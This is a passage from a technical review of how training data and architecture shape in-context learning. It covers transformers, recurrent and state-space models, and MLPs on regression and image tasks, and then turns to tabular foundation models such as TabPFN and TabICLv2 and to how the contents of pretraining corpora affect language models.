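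The signature could therefore be used to flag prompts outside the range a model handles well, as Hill and colleagues suggest. But it is weak evidence about which algorithm the model uses. The model reads off every answer along one fixed direction, so we should expect some regularity in the activations whenever its predictions are good, whatever algorithm produced them.

### More varied inputs in training

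Training on more varied inputs may help models that fail on unfamiliar ones, but how much it helps depends on the model.

Zhang and colleagues gave each training prompt its own covariance. They drew the variance λ of each input coordinate from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that some coordinates varied much more than others. Linear attention can't adapt to this, because it has to use one multiplier a for every prompt. With long prompts, it predicts aλ times the correct contribution from a coordinate with variance λ. The expected squared error per coordinate and the best multiplier are

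$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(1-a\lambda)^2\big],\qquad a=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]}=\frac{2}{6}=\frac13$$

The prediction is right for coordinates with a variance of 3, a third of the correct size for those with a variance of 1, and twice the correct size for those with a variance of 6. On average it is a third of the correct size. The remaining error is a third of the error from always predicting zero, and longer prompts can't reduce it. Varied training finds the layer's best compromise, but no single matrix suits all the prompts.

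Full transformers can do better because they can adjust to the inputs in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 20 inputs. Some models were trained with the same covariance in every prompt and others with random covariances, and all were tested on random covariances at several scales. The fixed-covariance models worked when the inputs had their usual overall size but failed when they were two or three times as large. The random-covariance models did better on these larger inputs but still didn't match least squares at three times the usual size.

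Hill and colleagues found much the same with scale alone. When transformers were trained at one input scale, their errors grew rapidly as the test scale moved away from it, in tests at up to 10 times the usual size. Mixing scales of 1, 2 and 3 in training greatly reduced the problem. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) recommends a similar method for problems with eight inputs, drawing new variances uniformly between 0 and 2 for each training prompt.

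Pure changes of scale have a simpler remedy. If a prompt's inputs are three times their usual size, dividing both the inputs and the outputs by 3 makes it look exactly like a training prompt. Dividing only the inputs would keep the function linear but triple its weights. Multiplying the model's answer by 3 then restores the original units. A skewed covariance is harder to remove because it takes a matrix calculation that is already most of the computation in least squares.

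Varying the training inputs doesn't prepare the model for every kind of change at test time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the error rose sharply once the test prompts were longer than the training prompts, with both fixed and random covariances. Least squares doesn't have this problem, since extra examples can't hurt it on noiseless data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each position in the prompt and never trains the vectors for positions beyond the training length.

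### A rule that works within a region

More than one procedure could produce predictions that agree with least squares. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a transformer that fits a straight line with one input by calculating the least-squares solution directly, using layer normalisation instead of gradient descent. Some trained networks relied mainly on this method but also used a second mechanism to improve the fit. Their training target was the least-squares estimate itself, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary training. In a related model with masked linear attention, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) found that one part of the network's output supplied the slope and another corrected the constant.

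Two methods with similar average accuracy can still disagree on particular prompts. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) searched for such prompts by altering example inputs to push a prediction towards a chosen wrong value. If transformers computed least squares, an alteration that changed one method's prediction should change the other's in the same way. Alterations designed against least squares had similar effects on some transformers, but those designed against transformers often led to very different predictions from the two methods. The disagreement grew as the chosen value became less typical of the training data.

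The evidence therefore supports the claim that training produces a rule that is accurate over a limited range of prompts, and that the training distribution largely determines that range. This is a weaker claim than "transformers learn least squares". In a single layer of linear attention, the rule is very close to one step of gradient descent, a textbook algorithm that is also accurate only over a limited range because training fixes the step size. For a standard 12-layer transformer, nobody has identified a textbook algorithm that matches both its successes and its failures. It may use a version of gradient descent that adapts to the prompt within limits, or an unnamed combination of methods.

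## What the architecture contributes

Almost every model so far has been a transformer. It is tempting to conclude that the training data determine the learning rule, but this runs together three claims, and each needs its own experiment:

- *Changing the data changes the rule when the architecture stays the same.* To test this, researchers train copies of one network on different distributions, as Garg and colleagues did with dense functions, sparse functions, decision trees and small neural networks.
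- *Changing the architecture changes the rule when the data stay the same.* This takes several architectures and one distribution. The networks need similar sizes or computing budgets, and enough tuning that none of them fails merely because of a bad learning rate.
- *The data alone determine the rule.* This takes a crossed design, in which every architecture trains on every distribution. On each distribution, all the architectures would have to learn the same rule.

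One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that data alone determines what a model learns to do in context. The tests also have to include prompts unlike those in training, because models that have learned the training distribution well will make the same predictions on prompts from it.

### Image classes

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied both the data and the architecture. They used the image-labelling problem in which Singh and colleagues later saw in-context learning fade. A model can label the handwritten character at the end of a prompt either by copying a label from the eight examples before it or by remembering one from training. To find out which it does, Chan and colleagues tested it on two new classes, with four examples of each and the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random,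 so guessing between the two labels would give 50% accuracy.

In ordinary text, a rare name that has just occurred is likely to occur again soon. Chan and colleagues imitated this *burstiness* with prompts in which three of the eight examples came from the query's class. Another three came from a second class, so the model could not find the answer by picking the most common label. In non-bursty prompts, they drew all the images at random. With 1,600 classes, the examples in these prompts include the query's class only about 0.5% of the time, so the model has to rely on memorised labels.

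The more bursty prompts the training data contained, the better the transformer learned in context and the less it memorised. When 90% of the prompts were bursty, increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did a further increase to 12,800 using rotated and mirrored characters. Giving each class several possible labels also encouraged in-context learning, as did more variation among the images within a class, which makes labels harder to memorise.

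In these experiments every class was equally common, and the transformer learned either to use the prompt or to memorise, but not both. Word frequencies in natural language are very uneven and roughly follow *Zipf's law*, under which the class of rank x has a probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 0, all classes are equally common. With α = 1 and 12,800 classes, the ten most common classes account for about 29% of all images, while the class of rank 10,000 accounts for about one in 100,000. This α is close to that of natural language, and with it the transformer memorised the common classes and still learned new ones from the prompt. With a more uneven distribution, it no longer learned in context.

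The result at α = 1 is a little weaker than it sounds, because the test considered only which of the two labels in the prompt the model scored higher. When Chan and colleagues included all labels, the model often predicted one that wasn't in the prompt, though it still did better than chance.

Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, which read a prompt item by item and carry forward a memory of fixed size. One was a plain recurrent network (RNN) and the other was an LSTM, which has gates that control what the memory keeps. All the networks trained on the same data, with 1,600 classes and 90% bursty prompts. Each of the three architectures was tested with two layers and with 12, using 15 combinations of learning rate and warm-up time at each depth, for a total of 90 runs. Some transformers learned in context, but none of the 60 recurrent networks got above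 chance. The recurrent networks were also no better than the transformers at memorising, so a stronger bias towards memorising can't explain the difference.

The models were only approximately matched in size. The 12-layer transformer had about 831,000 parameters and the 12-layer LSTM about 628,000, though with two layers the gap was only 11%. Suitable data were not enough for these recurrent networks under this training procedure, but they were trained on a single distribution, so the experiment didn't test whether other data would have helped them.

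Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, tested many more combinations of architecture and training data. They trained 13 architectures on the same kind of image problem, with bursty prompts making up 0%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the data. With no bursty prompts, no architecture learned in context. At 50%, a transformer with Llama 2's design did so readily, with a best accuracy of 93%, while one with GPT-2's design did not. At 90%, both succeeded. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference came from how the two designs encode positions in the prompt.

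Lee and colleagues' recurrent networks usually failed too, but some succeeded. With 90% bursty prompts, the best RNN reached 68% after 30,000 training steps, the best LSTM 67% and the best GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) 82%. The GRU fell to 57% by the end of training. Lee and colleagues attribute these successes to lucky settings, but the results still show that recurrent networks can learn in context on this problem. So the failure of all of Chan and colleagues' recurrent runs suggests that these networks seldom find the in-context rule, rather than that they can't represent it.

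In Lee and colleagues' experiments, every run reached nearly perfect accuracy on its training data, but different architectures learned different rules. This is strong evidence that the data alone do not determine the rule.

### Regression with other architectures

Lee and colleagues also trained the 13 architectures on linear regression, on recalling pairs of symbols and on sorting points into clusters. All of them learned the easy versions of these tasks. For linear functions of five inputs, every architecture's best run had an error below 0.02 after 31 examples, on the usual scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

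With 20 inputs, the architectures differed widely. The table gives errors for a selection of them. The last column is for prompts about four times as long as the longest training prompts, which had 32 examples. Least squares would have zero error in every column.

| Architecture | 31 examples, best run | 31 examples, average run | 127 examples, same best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Llama 2 design) | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
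| RetNet | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Mamba | 0.002 | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| RWKV | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| GRU | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| RNN | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

RetNet and RWKV use variants of linear attention that can also run as recurrent networks. Mamba keeps a running summary of the prompt, and each new item helps determine how much of the summary to keep. Two convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring items through sliding windows, were the least accurate of the 13 architectures within the training length. Their best runs still had errors of about 0.7 after 127 examples, though by then several other architectures had become even less accurate.

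The transformer, RetNet and Mamba were trained on identical data and learned rules that agree on prompts within the training length but differ on longer ones. After 31 examples, all three come close to least squares. On longer prompts, RetNet's error stays fairly low, while Mamba does worse than always answering zero. The GRU, which was hundreds of times less accurate than the transformer within the training length, is more accurate than the transformer beyond it.

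Networks can learn regression in context without attention or recurrence. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain feedforward networks that take in the whole prompt as one long list of numbers, and with the MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining information across positions and across features. The three architectures were compared at equal training computation, which is fairer than matching parameter counts because a parameter can require more computation in one architecture than in another.

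With linear functions of eight inputs and enough computation, the transformer, the Mixer and the plain MLP all came close to ridge regression. The transformer was slightly better when given little computation. With more than 26 examples in the prompt, the plain MLP did no better than always answering zero, whereas the Mixer stayed near the optimum. The plain MLP may have failed because it has separate weights for every number in the prompt, so it has to learn separately how to use each additional example.

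Tong and Pehlevan also repeated the experiment of Raventós and colleagues, in which the training tasks come from a finite list. All three architectures followed the memorising predictor when the list was short and ridge regression when it was long, but the transformer switched at a somewhat smaller number of tasks.

MLPs did better than transformers on three simple geometric problems. In one, the model is given six points and has to pick out the one that has been moved away from the rest. In training, this point was always moved by the same distance. When it was moved further in the test, which should make it easier to spot, the transformer got worse while the MLP remained perfect.

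Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, compared a transformer, Mamba and a hybrid of the two on nine problems, using models of roughly equal size. All three learned dense linear functions, sparse linear functions and small ReLU networks. They differed on other problems:

- Mamba did somewhat worse than the transformer on decision trees. It failed to retrieve vectors from a prompt of 32 pairs, where it had to return the partner of a given vector. Its running summary has a fixed size, while attention can look back at every pair.
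- When about 90% of a regression prompt consisted of dummy examples, Mamba did better than the transformer.
- On *sparse parity*, which is the "hidden pair" problem of Kim and colleagues, the transformer did no better than guessing, while Mamba learned it.

The hybrid, which puts Mamba blocks in place of the transformer's feedforward layers, did well on all nine problems.

The transformer's failure on parity probably reflects slow learning on one particular distribution rather than an inability to learn parity in context. Park and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps on parity alone. The transformers of Kim and colleagues needed more than twice as long to leave the plateau when trained on parity alone, but only a small fraction of that time when training included a second function class. A comparison with a fixed training budget and a single function class can easily make slow learning look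 like a limit of the architecture.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, likewise found that Mamba closely matched transformers on simple functions and on language problems. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) provides some theory for functions that apply a nonlinear curve to a single weighted sum of the inputs. It proves that a simplified Mamba, trained by gradient methods, can infer the relative weights in that sum from the prompt, and traces this ability to Mamba's gates. The simplified Mamba needs about as many examples in the prompt as a softmax transformer. In the paper's experiments, Mamba needed less pretraining data than transformers, but the theory doesn't explain why.

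### Size

Garg and colleagues trained transformers of three sizes on linear functions of 10 to 50 inputs. The smallest had three layers and 0.2 million parameters, the middle one had six layers and 1.2 million, and the largest was their usual 12-layer model with 9.5 million. They tested each model with twice as many examples as the function had inputs, so that least squares would be exact on noiseless prompts.

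Error rose with the number of input dimensions and fell with model size. Size often mattered more on prompts unlike those in training. Larger models were considerably more accurate when the inputs had a skewed covariance, or when the examples and the query lay in different orthants, even where the improvement on ordinary prompts was small. Two models can therefore perform almost equally well on the standard test and still differ in how well they generalize to other kinds of prompts.

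Some tests needed little model capacity. With noisy outputs, the mid-sized model was already about as accurate as least squares. When the query was orthogonal to all the examples, even the smallest model correctly predicted a value close to zero.

All three sizes trained for the same number of steps, so the larger models also used more computation. Their advantage may partly come from learning faster. More capacity doesn't always lead to the general rule. Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging a small model raised the number of tasks it needed before extra data moved it towards ridge regression, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider feedforward layers led to more memorising.

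### Depth and repeated layers

Depth did not affect the 120° threshold that Goddard and colleagues reported, but it matters a great deal when the scale of the inputs varies from prompt to prompt. In *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) worked out how many layers are necessary in this case. What they call a "task-diverse" setting varies the covariance of the inputs, not the number or spread of the weight vectors.

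Their main model is a stack of linear attention layers that update the predictions and leave the inputs alone. In the simplest case, each layer takes one step of gradient descent with its own fixed step size aₜ. If the inputs have variance λ in some direction, a step leaves a share 1 − aₜλ of the remaining error in the estimated weight. After L layers, the share left over is

$$r(\lambda)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}(1-a_t\lambda)$$

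The step sizes can't depend on the prompt, so the same ones must make r small for every variance that might occur. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that when variances range from 1 to κ, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to √κ. Step sizes based on Chebyshev polynomials achieve this rate. If the layers can also change the inputs, the number of layers needed grows only with log κ, so raising κ from 100 to 10,000 doubles it instead of multiplying it by ten.

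A *looped* transformer applies the same layer again and again, so all its step sizes are equal. This costs some accuracy in the simple case. For variances from 1 to 8, the formula gives the following values for the largest share of error left in any direction, with the best possible step sizes:

| Layers or loops | Separate step sizes | One repeated step size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
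| 4 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 0.13 |

But separate step sizes can do harm when the training data are narrow. Suppose the inputs have a variance of 1 in half the training prompts and 8 in the other half. A two-layer network can use step sizes of 1 and 1/8, which makes r zero for both variances. At a variance of 4.5, halfway between them, r is (1 − 4.5)(1 − 0.5625) ≈ −1.53, and the network does worse than one that always predicts zero.

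The looped version needs a compromise step size, which is 3/17 if the outputs are equally large in both kinds of prompt. This leaves a share of 0.68 at variance 1 and 0.17 at variance 8, so its training loss is much higher. At variance 4.5, however, it leaves only 0.04.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove that, for certain training distributions, some of the solutions with the lowest possible training loss have a test error that grows with depth L at least in proportion to 9^(L−1). Looped models avoid this if large variances are common enough in training. A looped model repeats the same step size, which must be less than about 2 divided by the largest variance to keep the error small at that variance. Every step then also reduces the error at all smaller variances.

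Their experiments agreed with the theory. They trained linear attention models with 10 inputs and 20 examples on two, five or nine input scales between 1 and 8, then tested them on scales up to 0.5 away from those in training. The looped models were more robust than ordinary models in every case, most clearly with only two training scales, and became fully robust with more. When the training scales filled the whole range evenly, looped models were also nearly as accurate as ordinary models of the same depth, so the average loss of accuracy from repeating a layer was smaller than the worst-case figures suggest.

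The theorem about growing errors shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. A deep network trained on only two scales has more layers than it needs to fit them, and it could use the extra layers to do well at the scales in between without raising its training loss. The training loss doesn't favour either kind of solution.

### What the training loss leaves open

In these cases several rules fit the training data equally well. The image problem is similar when all the prompts are bursty, because copying a label from the prompt and remembering it from training give the same answer. Something other than the training objective must then determine which rule the model learns, and the architecture is an obvious candidate. It probably explains why Xie and colleagues' LSTM did better than their transformer on unusual prompts, although the two had nearly the same loss on ordinary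 text.

The transformers of Raventós and colleagues pose a harder problem. Above the threshold they followed ridge regression, although the memorising predictor had a lower training loss. The objective was not indifferent here, since it favoured the rule that the networks did not learn. One can split the excess loss into two parts:

$$L_{\text{trained}}-L_{\text{mem}}=\big(L_{\text{best}}-L_{\text{mem}}\big)+\big(L_{\text{trained}}-L_{\text{best}}\big)$$

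Here L_mem is the loss of the memorising predictor, and L_best is the lowest loss the network could reach with any weights. The first difference on the right depends on what the architecture can compute, and the second depends on the optimiser, the starting weights and the length of training.

For a single layer of linear attention, the architecture accounts for much of the excess, because the layer can't compute the exponential weights that the memorising predictor needs. For the eight-layer transformer of Raventós and colleagues, the architecture's share is unclear. Storing 32,768 tasks with eight weights each takes about 262,000 numbers. A standard network of that shape has roughly 1.6 million parameters, so it might well have room for them. But it has only about 4,000 feedforward units, too few for each task to have its own, and comparing every task with the prompt may be harder than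 storing them all.

Attention itself is unlikely to be the reason transformers switch to ridge regression, since Tong and Pehlevan found that MLPs and Mixers switch to it as well. A more plausible reason is something the three architectures share, such as gradient-based training or the difficulty of storing a long list in any network. To separate these, researchers would have to change the optimiser while keeping the architecture and the data fixed. The cross-architecture studies vary the optimiser very little. Chan et al., Lee et al. and Park et al. all used Adam or its close relative AdamW, and at most varied settings such as the learning rate.

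Smaller changes to the training procedure also affect what a network learns. For example, penalising large weights changed the outcome in experiments by Raventós and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues. In the Markov chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, the random seed alone could determine whether a network ever learned the general rule. Near the threshold for learning that rule, the data, architecture and optimiser together are therefore not enough to predict which rule a network learns.

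## From synthetic functions to tabular and language models

Of the data used in practice, tables most closely resemble the synthetic prompts. A hospital might keep one row for each past patient, with columns for age, blood pressure and whether the patient was readmitted. The complete rows serve as examples, and a new patient's row is the query. Many of the best current models for tables are transformers that learn from such rows in context, and many of these were pretrained only on synthetic tables. A computer program generates those tables, so researchers can change the pretraining task distribution by rewriting the program and then train again.

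### Prior-data fitted networks

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method behind these models the year before Garg and colleagues published their regression experiments. Müller and colleagues call the trained model a *prior-data fitted network*. It is trained much as Garg and colleagues' models are, on small datasets generated from randomly drawn functions.

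Unlike the regression models, the network outputs a probability distribution over possible answers. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Like the squared error, this loss splits on average into a part that no network can reduce and a gap from the ideal Bayesian prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q_\theta)\big]$$

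Here D is the set of labelled examples, q is the network's distribution for the query x, and p is the exact Bayesian distribution under the prior. H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the examples, and KL measures how far q is from p. The target is now the whole distribution rather than only its mean.

Müller and colleagues first tested the method on a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth curves whose exact predictions can be calculated with a formula. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. They then also made the smoothness of the curves random, so no formula gives the exact predictions. The network came closer to the ideal predictions than two standard approximations, and was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

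The method requires only samples from the prior. It doesn't need an explicit probability density, so the prior can be any distribution that a program can sample from, however complicated.

### Tables from random causal models

TabPFN applied this idea to small tables. Its training tables come mainly from *structural causal models*, which consist of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a function that computes each effect from its causes.

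For example, suppose each row has its own random number a, which causes two others, b = |a| and c = 3a. The label is "yes" if b is above 1, and the table shows only c and the label. A row with a = 0.5 appears as (1.5, no), and a row with a = −2 as (−6, yes). The network has to infer from such rows that values of c far from zero go with "yes", although c doesn't cause the label.

The company Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, has not released the program that generated the training tables for its second version. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, released theirs, which keeps the causal framework and works roughly as follows:

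1. Choose the size of the table, with between 2 and 100 columns and, for classification, 2 to 10 classes.
2. Draw a random graph of up to 32 variables, with no loops.
3. Give each variable a random function of its causes. There are eight types, including linear and quadratic functions, small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees.
4. For each row, put random numbers into the variables that have no causes and compute the others in order.
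5. Assign the columns and the label to randomly chosen variables. Whatever no column displays acts as noise.
6. Discard the table if a simple tree-based method can't predict its labels better than a constant guess.

In the main stage of training, filtering removed about 35% of classification tables and 25% of regression tables. Qu and colleagues also used heavy-tailed random numbers to decide which variables to connect, so unusual graphs appear more often.

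TabICLv2 was trained on about 35 million tables, compared with about 83 million for its predecessor TabICL and 130 million for the second version of TabPFN. The program that generates the tables keeps producing new ones, as in Garg and colleagues' main experiment, so the model has no short list of tasks to memorise.

### How far these models have come

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published TabPFN's second version in *Nature*. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on a later version, it was the first pretrained model for tables to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Such trees, including XGBoost, had been the default method for decades. The model has since grown considerably, as figures from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) show:

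| Version | Rows | Input columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

In September 2026, a variant of TabPFN-3.5 that uses extra computation on each prediction ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. It won 96% of its comparisons with the best method that was not a pretrained model for tables, and 57% of its comparisons with Google's TabFM, its closest pretrained competitor.

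A transformer trained on synthetic tables can outperform methods fitted to the real data. This is much stronger evidence of practical value than any linear regression result, since least squares was already available for that problem.

The models are weaker when the test rows differ systematically from the examples. On one benchmark, tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still did best on tables whose test rows came from a later time or a different group, such as a new hospital. They also did best on very large tables, which partly explains their lead in the other two cases. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best older methods in those two cases. Prior Labs had added training tables whose test rows come from a different group, but it also doubled the network's width and changed how the network reads each cell, so the improvement can't be credited to the new tables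 alone.

### Changing the prior and keeping the network

Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Mitra*, separated the two by training one kind of network on data from different generators. Besides causal models, they used five generators based on decision trees. Four of these fit a tree-based method to random data, then label new random inputs with the fitted trees. The fifth builds random forests without fitting them to data.

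The table shows how some of the resulting models performed on real classification datasets. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Elo is a rating system from chess, and a 63-point lead means winning about 59% of comparisons.

| Training tables | AUC | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Causal models only | 0.857 | 1000 |
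| Extra trees only | 0.847 | 883 |
| Random forests only | 0.831 | 815 |
| Causal models + random forests | 0.858 | 1005 |
| Causal models + directly built forests | 0.862 | 1058 |
| Causal models + extra trees | 0.866 | 1063 |
| Causal models + extra trees + gradient boosting | 0.870 | 1076 |
| All six generators | 0.868 | 1062 |

Extra trees are a kind of forest whose splits are chosen more randomly. Adding a suitable second generator clearly helped, but using more than three brought no further improvement on this test. Zhang and colleagues still used all six in the final model, partly because the full mixture did better when prompts had few examples.

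They recommend adding a generator if models trained on the others predict its tables badly. The random forests don't fit this advice. A model trained on causal tables had an AUC of only 0.708 on the random forest tables, the lowest for any generator, yet including those tables in training raised the rating by just 5 points. They are hard for every model, and even one trained on them reached only 0.761.

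The gap between those two scores may be a better guide, because it measures how much there is to gain from training on the generator. Adding extra trees, which had a gap of 0.120, to the causal models raised the rating by 63 points. The increase was 28 points for gradient boosting (gap 0.079), 25 for single decision trees (0.075) and 5 for random forests (0.053). But the directly built forests raised the rating by 58 points with a gap of only 0.024, so it is not yet clear what makes a good addition.

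Mitra's headline results also depend on fine-tuning, which adjusts the network's weights to each new table and so goes beyond in-context learning. On 137 datasets, Mitra had a rating of 1136 with fine-tuning, ahead of TabPFN v2's 1107 without it. When both models used only in-context learning and averaged several predictions, Mitra's rating was 1046, below TabPFN v2's 1107.

### When a better prior needs a different network

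Qu and colleagues came close to a crossed design by training their new network on the older TabICL tables and the older network on their new tables.

The new network trained on the old tables did worse than the original TabICL, and its validation loss began to rise halfway through training. When trained on the new tables, the old network only matched the original. Qu and colleagues conclude that the new architecture needs more varied training data and that the old one can make little use of it.

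The conclusion about the old network is less certain. These test runs used about 18 million tables (280,000 steps of 64 tables each), while the original TabICL had trained on about 83 million. The runs matched the original with about a fifth of the data, which might mean that the new tables did help, although the training procedure also differed.

Changing the prior had the largest effect of all the changes tested in the TabICLv2 experiments. Three others, including a different optimiser, each made a difference of about 100 Elo points. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of specialised and general-purpose models, attributes the assumptions built into TabPFN mainly to its synthetic tasks rather than its architecture. The TabICLv2 results support this emphasis, but they also show that a good task distribution can fail to help a network that is poorly suited to it.

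### Do the synthetic tables resemble real ones?

Goddard and colleagues' sphere experiments used an angle to measure how much of the task space training covered. In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar measure for tables. They described each table by 21 numbers, such as the share of missing cells, the skew of the columns and the strength of the link between columns and label. They then generated 1,024 tables from each of four models' priors. They counted a real dataset as covered if it was at least as close to one of these synthetic tables as that table's fifth-nearest synthetic neighbour.

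The TabICLv2 prior covered 57.9% of TabArena's 38 classification datasets, more than any of the other priors. The exact percentage means little on its own, because it ranges from 36.8% to 84.2% as the definition of "close" changes from the nearest neighbour to the twentieth. The ranking of the priors stayed the same across these definitions.

Models whose priors came closer to the real datasets also tended to predict better, mostly because TabICLv2 ranked first in both respects. Once Zhao and colleagues subtracted each model's average closeness, the relation mostly disappeared, so closeness doesn't reliably predict which datasets a model will do well on. Because the four models also differ in architecture and training, this is an indirect test of spread, and a much weaker one than training the same network on caps of different widths.

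### Counting the tasks in a table

Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, found a way to vary the number of tasks using real data. They define a task as a choice of one column to predict and a set of other columns to predict it from. A table with k columns then contains

$$k\,(2^{k-1}-1)$$

tasks, if at least one other column must be present. Ten columns give 5,110 tasks and 20 give about 10.5 million, while extra rows add none.

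Shaheen and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on a single real table. They fixed the architecture and training method, kept all the rows and columns, and limited only the number of tasks available for training. The AUC on other datasets was barely above 0.5 with five tasks but good with tens of thousands, and this held for every training table they tried.

This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that transformers need many training tasks to do well on new ones. It doesn't test for a threshold, because no formula gives the memorising and generalising predictors for real tables. The tasks here also overlap heavily because they all come from the same columns, whereas the regression tasks were drawn independently.

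Other results fit the same explanation. Across 88 single-table models, the number of columns was the best predictor of how well a model transferred, and the number of rows hardly mattered. In one table of American colleges, removing about 70% of the columns reduced the model's performance to that of a linear model, but removing more than 70% of the rows left it close to that of a random forest.

Data quality also matters. Shaheen and colleagues also trained on 1,732 real tables. Using only the 607 with at least 30 columns made the model worse, presumably because this removed many simple tasks found nowhere else. Removing near-duplicate columns from each table, and then skipping tables left with fewer than five columns, gave the best results on regression.

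They find the Bayesian account unsatisfying because it requires the prior to cover the test tasks, and a single table can't cover everything. They propose instead that the model learns to find relevant examples in its prompt and combine their labels. Their objection is fair if the prior has to be exactly the training distribution. Transformers trained on long lists or wide caps don't follow that version of the account either. But finding similar examples can't fully explain what transformers do on every function class, since averaging the nearest examples did far worse than the transformer on linear functions. Their single-table models also retrieved similar rows in a built-in step at test time, which may explain some of the transfer.

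### What counts as a task in text

Weight vectors and choices of columns are easy to count, but text has no agreed definition of a task, so there is no agreed count of the tasks in a corpus. The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" could be an example of naming capitals, recalling facts about countries or completing English sentences. Each choice gives a different number of tasks for the same corpus.

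Text doesn't mark where one task ends and another begins. A web page may mix a translation, a calculation and a list of names, and a language model trains on all of it by predicting the next word. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial documents that each had a single hidden concept, whereas real documents don't. A threshold such as 2¹⁴ tasks therefore has no clear counterpart in text. No one can write down the memorising and generalising predictors for a web-sized corpus either, so a model can't be compared with an exact standard.

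Researchers can still change a corpus and measure the effect on in-context learning. Three studies did this in different ways before the current generation of models.

In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning by a Large-scale Language Model*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained Korean language models on text from different sources. They found that in-context learning depended heavily on the source, and that a larger corpus didn't necessarily produce it. Combining corpora could produce it even when none of them did so alone. Models that predicted the next word better were not always better at in-context learning. The benefit of combining sources resembles that of mixing function classes, but sources also differ in vocabulary, style and topic, so one can't tell which difference mattered.

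In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) searched a corpus for passages that help in-context learning. They selected passages that would change the model's weights in much the same direction as training on prompts with worked examples. Further training on a small set of these passages improved in-context learning by up to 18%. The passages contained more rare words than other text and were harder, in that distant context helped less with predicting the next word. They were no closer in subject to the test tasks than other text.

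The rare words are similar to the image experiments of Chan and colleagues, in which many classes and an uneven distribution favoured in-context learning. But a rare word is not the same as a rare task, and the passages also differed from other text in several ways at once.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) came closest to removing a suspected cause of in-context learning, in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template, such as two entries in a list of countries and their capitals. They found these pairs by checking whether training on one phrase made the other easier to predict. Removing parallel structures from the training data reduced in-context accuracy by 51%, while removing the same kind of material at random reduced it by 2%.

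This partly answers Shen and colleagues' objection that language models, unlike models trained on synthetic functions, don't train on exercises in the format of the test. Ordinary text seems to contain many informal exercises of this kind, and in-context learning depends on them. The experiment doesn't show how many different templates a model needs, which would correspond to the number of pretraining tasks in the synthetic experiments.

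### Steering a 32-billion-parameter model

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training* (September 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues studied a much larger model and tracked how its behaviour changed during training. They tested checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OLMo 3, a family of language models whose developers released many of these checkpoints along with the training data.

In one test, the prompt contains 32 simple arithmetic problems whose answers count upwards from 1 (8 − 7, 1 + 1, 192 − 189, and so on). The query then breaks the pattern. For example, it might be 68 − 62, where continuing the count gives 33 and subtracting gives 6. The test has 494 such queries.

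Both rules give the correct answer for every example, so the examples can't show which rule is right. By Bayes' theorem, taking the questions as given, the odds between the two rules after the prompt equal the prior odds. The test therefore measures which rule the model favours when the evidence is neutral.

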